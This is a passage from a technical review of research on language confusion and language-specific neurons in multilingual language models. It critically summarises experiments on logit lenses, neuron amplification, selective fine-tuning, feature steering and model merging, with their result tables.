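Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026), in *LINGUAMAP*, instead retrained only the layers nearest the output. With the logit lens, they found that words in the target language became more probable in Qwen3-32B only after layer 55 of 64. They then fine-tuned its last two layers on questions with English instructions, with the reasoning and answers in the language of the question. The table shows results for prompts of this mixed kind, on general knowledge questions and maths problems:

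| Layers trained | Knowledge: right language | Knowledge: accuracy | Maths: right language | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 60.5% | 6.8% | 57.0% |
| All | 99.9% | 78.8% | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| Last two | 99.6% | 74.4% | 98.6% | 84.6% |
| Random selection | 98.3% | 1.7% | 53.8% | 0.0% |

Training the last two layers worked nearly as well as training all the layers, so the state that reaches the last two must contain enough information to choose the intended language. This doesn't show that the original error arose in those layers. The instructions were in English, so an answer in English was arguably reasonable, and the training may only have taught the model which language the researchers wanted. The random selection is a poor control because it destroyed the model's ability to do the tasks. Training a block of neighbouring middle layers, with training settings tuned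 for that block, would be a fairer comparison.

Training can also target the signal that builds up before a model switches language. Deng and colleagues added a penalty during fine-tuning whenever the unwanted language's features rose above their usual level in several layers. In Gemma-2-2B, unexpected Chinese appeared in 0.42% of responses after this training, compared with 0.74% after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.67% when the penalty was applied to the probabilities of Chinese tokens instead. This suggests that some of the tendency to switch develops before the output step. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to Qwen models, includes the same method among its uses.

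Late layers may also have to override a language choice that is present halfway through the model. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, tested this in the base version of Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers. They copied the residual stream at the last token of one translation prompt into another prompt, one layer at a time. When the first prompt asked for English and the second for another language, copying had almost no effect before layer 15. At layers 15 and 16 the output switched to English, and copying a state from an unrelated sentence worked just as well. The meaning of the sentence began to transfer only at layer 17, and the choice of a specific language other than English began to transfer only at layer 24.

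Qian and Scherrer interpret the signal at layers 15 and 16 as a default towards English. On that view, confusion happens when later layers fail to replace the default with the intended language. But the copied states came from prompts that asked for English, so this experiment alone can't show whether the signal is a default or a result of that instruction. The experiment also used translation prompts with examples, not the chat prompts where confusion is most common.

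### Language mixing in reasoning

Reasoning models often mix languages in the intermediate steps they write before answering. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) gave such models logic puzzles in six languages. Mixing was most common when the puzzle was in neither English nor Chinese, and it generally increased with difficulty. The final answers stayed closer to the user's language than the intermediate steps did.

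A logit-lens analysis traced which script a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, built on Llama 3.3, favoured at each layer. On Hindi puzzles, Latin script dominated and Hindi's own script appeared only in the final layers. The Latin share increased with difficulty both inside the model and in its written steps. Across three models, the correlations between the internal and written shares were 0.89 to 0.92 for Hindi puzzles and 0.72 to 0.78 for Arabic ones.

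These correlations are weak evidence that an internal preference causes the mixing. They cover only seven levels of difficulty, and two quantities that both rise with difficulty will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The layers nearest the output are also bound to favour the script the model is about to write.

Mixing can also be useful. When Wang and colleagues allowed only Latin script in the reasoning steps, accuracy on the Hindi puzzles was 44 to 115% higher than with unrestricted reasoning. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traces English–Chinese mixing mainly to reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Restricting the models to one language lowered their accuracy on a set of maths problems. If the reward depends only on the final answer, the model isn't rewarded for keeping its steps in the user's language. This kind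 of mixing may therefore have a different cause from a stray word in a finished answer. Wang and colleagues' script-level analysis doesn't show whether language-specific neurons are involved.

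## Do interventions on these neurons improve performance?

Boosting or retraining language-specific neurons sometimes raises a model's scores in a language, but most of the large gains seem to come from getting the model to write in the right language or give a usable answer. There is little evidence that these interventions make a model better at the task itself.

Translation shows the difference. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* tested translation from English while holding the target language's LAPE neurons at a high value. Averaging its results for SeaLLMs-v3-7B over 16 target languages gives these BLEU scores:

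| Prompt | Unaltered | Neurons amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't name the target language | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| Names the target language | 13.3 | 12.7 |

Amplifying these neurons improves translation scores by ten points when nothing in the prompt identifies the target language, but it makes translations slightly worse when the prompt names the language. The gain therefore comes from getting the model to write in the right language, and naming the language in the prompt helps more than amplification does.

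### Retraining the neurons on a few hundred documents

The best-known positive result comes from Zhao and colleagues. They used parallel detection to find each language's neurons in the base version of Mistral 7B, then trained only those neurons, about 0.1% of the model's parameters, to predict the text of 400 Wikipedia documents in that language.

Across German, French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, the models' average scores rose by 3.4 points on maths problems, 4.4 on questions about passages, 4.3 on everyday knowledge and 2.3 on summaries, or 3.6 points overall. The next table shows average scores for four languages in which the model was weaker. The English row averages the four retrained models.

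| Language tested | Original model | Random neurons trained | Language-specific neurons trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 32.7 | 32.7 | 34.9 |
| Thai | 25.6 | 25.2 | 28.5 |
| Arabic | 21.7 | 21.2 | 23.4 |
| Swahili | 15.1 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| English | 41.1 | 40.8 | 44.6 |

The four languages gained about 2.2 points on average. English gained 3.5, although none of the training text was in English.

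The English gain fits better with languages sharing neurons than with Zhao and colleagues' interpretation that different neurons are responsible for different languages. If the Swahili neurons served only Swahili, retraining them should have barely changed English performance. Parallel detection does not compare languages, so the retrained sets may well include neurons that the model uses for all languages.

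The random control shows that the choice of neurons matters, but it doesn't establish whether the gain depends on matching neurons to their language. Parallel detection selects neurons that contribute a lot to a layer's output, while most random neurons contribute little, so small changes to the random neurons would hardly affect any language. Training the Thai neurons on Swahili text would be a better test.

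Training on 800 documents gave worse results than training on 400, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to overfitting to Wikipedia. They suggest adding textbooks and websites. The training may also have taught the model little about the language and mostly changed something general, such as how a base model formats its answers. That would explain why English improved too, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

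### The negative result

Mondal and colleagues asked whether language-specific neurons could help a model apply a skill learned in English to another language. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo on English examples of a task and tested them on the same task in other languages. One task was XNLI, in which the model judges whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other was XQuAD, in which the model extracts the answer to a question from a passage.

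In their first intervention, they overwrote the activations of the target language's neurons during the test. The table shows results for LAPE neurons, with accuracy for XNLI and the percentage of exactly matching answers for XQuAD:

| Task, model and language | Unaltered | Set to average | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Llama, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.8 |
| XNLI, Llama, Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.4 |
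| XNLI, Llama, Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| XNLI, Mistral, Vietnamese | 80.5 | 80.4 | 79.2 |
| XNLI, Mistral, Hindi | 76.1 | 69.8 | 74.9 |
| XNLI, Mistral, Urdu | 66.8 | 66.5 | 66.9 |
| XQuAD, Llama, Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 32 |
| XQuAD, Llama, Hindi | 38 | 40 | 23 |
| XQuAD, Llama, Chinese | 56 | 10 | 33 |
| XQuAD, Mistral, Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 13 |
| XQuAD, Mistral, Hindi | 38 | 35 | 22 |
| XQuAD, Mistral, Chinese | 47 | 24 | 14 |

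They also tried higher and lower values, and neurons chosen with their own percentile score. Many settings seriously reduced performance. The largest gain under any setting was 0.6 points on XNLI and 5 points on XQuAD, the latter for Llama in Chinese with the percentile neurons set to their average.

Zeroing the neurons that LAPE identifies lowered XNLI scores by 0.9 points on average, but lowered XQuAD scores by about 20. Mondal and colleagues' conclusion that zeroing the neurons doesn't greatly harm task performance therefore holds for XNLI but not for XQuAD. XNLI only requires the model to choose among three labels, whereas XQuAD requires it to produce words in the target language. If zeroing these neurons barely lowers performance on a task, boosting them probably won't improve it much.

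Exact matching also exaggerates some of the losses on XQuAD. When Llama's Chinese neurons were set to their average, exact matches fell from 56% to 10%, but a score for partial overlap fell only from 77.5 to 62.8, so many answers must still have been largely right.

The second intervention was fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two small matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it. Mondal and colleagues used a mask $M$ to limit the change to selected neurons:

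$$W' = W + M \otimes (BA)$$

Entries of $M$ are 1 for the selected neurons and 0 elsewhere. Training also updated the attention layers and the part of the model that outputs the label.

The choice of which neurons to train made almost no difference to Llama's XNLI scores. Training the English LAPE neurons, the target language's LAPE neurons or both gave 80.1 or 80.2 in Vietnamese, 74.9 in Hindi and 69.8 to 70.0 in Urdu. Training ten random neurons in each layer gave 80.1, 74.8 and 69.8.

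The English training data may explain this. The gradient for a neuron's output row $v_j$, which tells the training process how to change it, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_t a_j(t)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial h(t)}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $a_j(t)$ the neuron's activation at token $t$ and $h(t)$ the layer's output there. A neuron selected because it is active on Urdu and mostly inactive on English has activations near zero on English examples. Those examples therefore provide little information about what the neuron should do on Urdu text. Zhao and colleagues trained on text in the target language, so the two fine-tuning results don't contradict each other.

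Mondal and colleagues offer a different explanation for their results as a whole. They suggest that the neurons also help solve the task, so overwriting them destroys information the model needs.

### Adding activations instead of replacing them

*Language Arithmetics* reports better results from adding a neuron's average activation to its current value. It tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on translation, XQuAD, XNLI and Belebele. Most language combinations showed no effect or modest improvements, and the largest gains were 10 to 20%. Activating the target language's neurons usually helped, as did activating those of a related language. Gains were more consistent for translation and XQuAD than for Belebele and XNLI, where some scores fell.

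The paper gives three reasons why its results differ from those of Mondal and colleagues:

- It covers more languages, and more varied ones. This can't explain the conflict, because Hindi and Urdu gained unusually often in *Language Arithmetics* and barely at all in the earlier study.
- Adding preserves more of the context than replacing does. This is plausible, since replacement gives a neuron the same value at every token. But the paper compares the two methods only on changing the output language, where adding worked better, and not on these four tasks.
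- It didn't train the models on the tasks. This probably matters most, because it left the models with much more room to improve.

Before any intervention, the models had a lot of room to improve on XNLI, where guessing would give about 33%. Llama scored 35.8% in Vietnamese, 28.9% in Hindi and 13.0% in Urdu, compared with 80.5%, 75.0% and 70.0% after English task training in the earlier study. Mistral Nemo scored between 32.7% and 34.9% in all 15 languages.

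A score of 13% suggests that Llama often failed to give one of the three permitted answers. Anything that made it choose one would raise the score, even if the choice were random. This could explain why activating the neurons of almost any language improved performance in Hindi and Urdu. The paper suggests instead that some neurons serve several functions.

Testing both methods on the same models, with and without task training, would show how much each difference matters. Until then, the gains in *Language Arithmetics* are better evidence that activating neurons can help a model without task training produce an acceptable answer than that it improves reasoning in the language.

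### Amplifying one language's neurons while testing another

*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* also tested six models on three sets of questions. Include-lite covers regional knowledge, XWinograd tests commonsense reasoning, and XCOPA asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Averaging the six models gives these changes in accuracy, in points:

| Test | Neurons of the language tested | Neurons of other languages |
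|---|---|---|
| Include-lite | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| XWinograd | +0.2 | −5.5 |
| XCOPA | −0.1 | −3.3 |

Amplifying a language's own neurons had almost no effect on average performance, though some languages gained up to 10%. On XCOPA, the SeaLLMs models improved in several low-resource languages, including Quechua and Swahili. Amplifying another language's neurons usually lowered performance, and amplifying the English ones consistently lowered XWinograd scores.

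Amplifying a language's own neurons modestly lowered perplexity on ordinary text in most languages. A model can therefore become slightly better at predicting text in a language without answering more questions correctly in it.

### Strengthening features just before the answer

The largest recent gains come from learned features. Wang and Koehn (2026), in *Strengthening Target-Language Features*, used sparse autoencoders on the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B. For each language, they compared feature activations on 500 FLORES sentences with the average for other languages and selected the three features that differed most. They combined these into a vector and added it to the residual stream once, after the last layer at the prompt's last token. The model then chose among answer letters.

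They picked the strength $\alpha$ for each language on separate validation questions. The results are averages over nine languages for XCOPA and XNLI and five for PAWS-X, which asks whether two sentences mean the same:

| Test | Guessing | Unaltered | Steered | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOPA | 50.0 | 54.5 | 65.8 | 8.1 to 14.5 |
| XNLI | 33.3 | 45.6 | 49.8 | 1.7 to 6.4 |
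| PAWS-X | 50.0 | 54.8 | 62.6 | 6.7 to 9.0 |

Using the same intervention strength of 0.6 for every language and test gave smaller gains of 4.8, 1.6 and 5.1 points. Qwen2.5-7B also improved on XCOPA, from 58.8% to 62.2%.

These gains are unlikely to be sampling noise, but the position of the intervention suggests a simple cause. After the last layer, the model only rescales the state $x$ and compares it with the output vectors. Writing $e_A$ and $e_B$ for the output vectors of the two letters, with the fixed part of the rescaling included, the model chooses A when

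$$(e_A - e_B)\cdot x + \alpha\,(e_A - e_B)\cdot v > 0$$

The second term is the same for every question in a language, so steering pushes all the answers equally far towards A or B. With XNLI's three options, steering adds a fixed amount to each letter's score.

Suppose a model scores answer A above answer B by 3 points when A is right and by 1 point when B is right. The model always answers A and gets 50% if each answer is right half the time. Lowering A's lead by 2 points on every question makes all the answers correct without improving the model's comprehension of the questions. Intervening on the language features may likewise have corrected a preference for one letter. A fixed correction chosen on the validation questions, without using language features, could have the same effect.

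None of the comparisons in the study tests this. One control used a multiple of the state itself as the steering vector. Accuracy stayed at or very near the baseline because enlarging the whole state at this point doesn't change which letter has the highest score. Steering with the three most different dimensions of the residual stream, instead of features, raised PAWS-X accuracy by only 0.4 points, but those vectors may have favoured a letter less strongly.

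Other results fit the same explanation. Removing the top-ranked feature raised accuracy by 10.5 points in Estonian and lowered it by 5.5 in Chinese, with almost no change on average. When Wang and Koehn converted Chinese questions into Latin letters, the selected features became much less active, but the same steering vectors raised accuracy by 14.8 points on XNLI and 7.4 on PAWS-X, while accuracy fell by half a point on Chinese XCOPA.

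Gemma's low starting scores also suggest a problem with the answer format. The same model solved 80.5% of maths problems in German, Spanish, French and Japanese, so poor French is unlikely to be the reason it barely beat guessing on French sentences. The multiple-choice prompts didn't use the chat format the model was tuned on. On the maths problems, where the model writes out a solution, steering raised accuracy by only 0.6 points.

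Performance can also improve without moving the state towards the target language. Projecting it towards English worked better on XCOPA and PAWS-X, reaching 67.5% on the latter, but had almost no effect on XNLI. On the XCOPA validation questions, steering at layer 6 worked slightly better than steering at the last layer. Later layers can respond differently to each question after an early intervention, so the argument about a constant push doesn't apply at layer 6. Testing layer 6 with a better prompt would better show whether language features can help a model solve a task.

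### Using neuron counts to design models

Researchers can also use language-specific neurons as a guide without changing their activations. In response to the negative result, *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) examines whether shared neurons could help instead. It measures neuron overlap between languages and uses it to choose a "bridge" language to support inference in the target language.

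Li and Yanaka turned neuron counts into a formula for placing experts in their Greek extension of Llama-3.2-3B. Let $S_\ell$ be the number of different units in layer $\ell$ that are specific to English or Greek. The layer receives

$$E_\ell = 1 + \text{round}\left(5\cdot\frac{S_\ell - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}\right)$$

experts. Layer 0, which has the most such units, receives six experts, layer 21 receives four and layer 10 only one.

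They trained the experts on 2 billion tokens of Greek while keeping the original weights fixed, then trained the part that chooses between experts. Their comparison was LayerMoE, an earlier method that gives more experts to layers where the two languages' attention states are less alike. Averaging the four tests in the study gives:

| Model | Experts | Greek | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 45.4 | 64.5 |
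| LayerMoE | 84 | 50.3 | 64.1 |
| Allocation by neuron counts | 49 | 48.4 | 64.6 |

Compared with LayerMoE, allocating experts by neuron counts uses 42% fewer experts and preserves English slightly better, but its gain in Greek is nearly two points smaller than LayerMoE's five-point gain. The trade-off is similar for Turkish and Hungarian.

Li and Yanaka conclude that the placement of experts matters more than their number. Their experiments don't establish this, because no other method used 49 experts. A version that used only English neuron counts did worse in Greek, but it also had only 37 experts. A comparison with 49 experts spread evenly, or placed by LayerMoE's rule, would show whether the neuron counts help.

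### What happens when specialised models are merged

If each language had its own neurons, it should be fairly easy to train a separate model for each language and combine the results. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, tried this with Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct. They fine-tuned separate copies to translate between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, with one copy for each direction. Then they merged the copies by combining their weights. In the simplest method, the merged weights are

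$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta_i$ a fine-tuned copy and $\alpha_i$ the weight given to its changes. The table shows average BLEU scores over the four languages, with each specialist tested only on its own language:

| Direction | Original | Specialists | Best merged model | Worst merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
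| Into English | 10.8 | 32.6 | 22.1 | 21.4 |
| From English | 2.3 | 18.2 | 3.6 | 0.3 |

Merging specialist models kept about two-thirds of their average score when they all wrote English, but only a fifth when they wrote different languages. Merging just two models, one for each translation direction of the same language pair, also lost much of their ability. The best merged model scored 10.2 when translating from English into Hindi, compared with 29.2 for the specialist.

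To look for the cause, Gain and colleagues applied a measure based on LAPE separately to the source sentence and its translation. The fine-tuned models used largely the same neurons rather than separate sets for their languages, but training had changed the upper layers' representations of the output language in incompatible ways.

Adding together the changes from models trained for different languages can cause trouble within a single neuron. Suppose Hindi training changes the neuron's output row $v_j$ by $\Delta_{\text{Hindi}}$ and Tamil training changes it by $\Delta_{\text{Tamil}}$. The combined row is $v_j + \Delta_{\text{Hindi}} + \Delta_{\text{Tamil}}$, so whenever the neuron is active while the model writes Hindi, it also adds the Tamil change. The changes are more likely to agree when all the models write English. Restoring the upper layers of the model trained for the target language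 improved the translations, so Gain and colleagues suggest keeping separate upper layers and choosing between them by output language.
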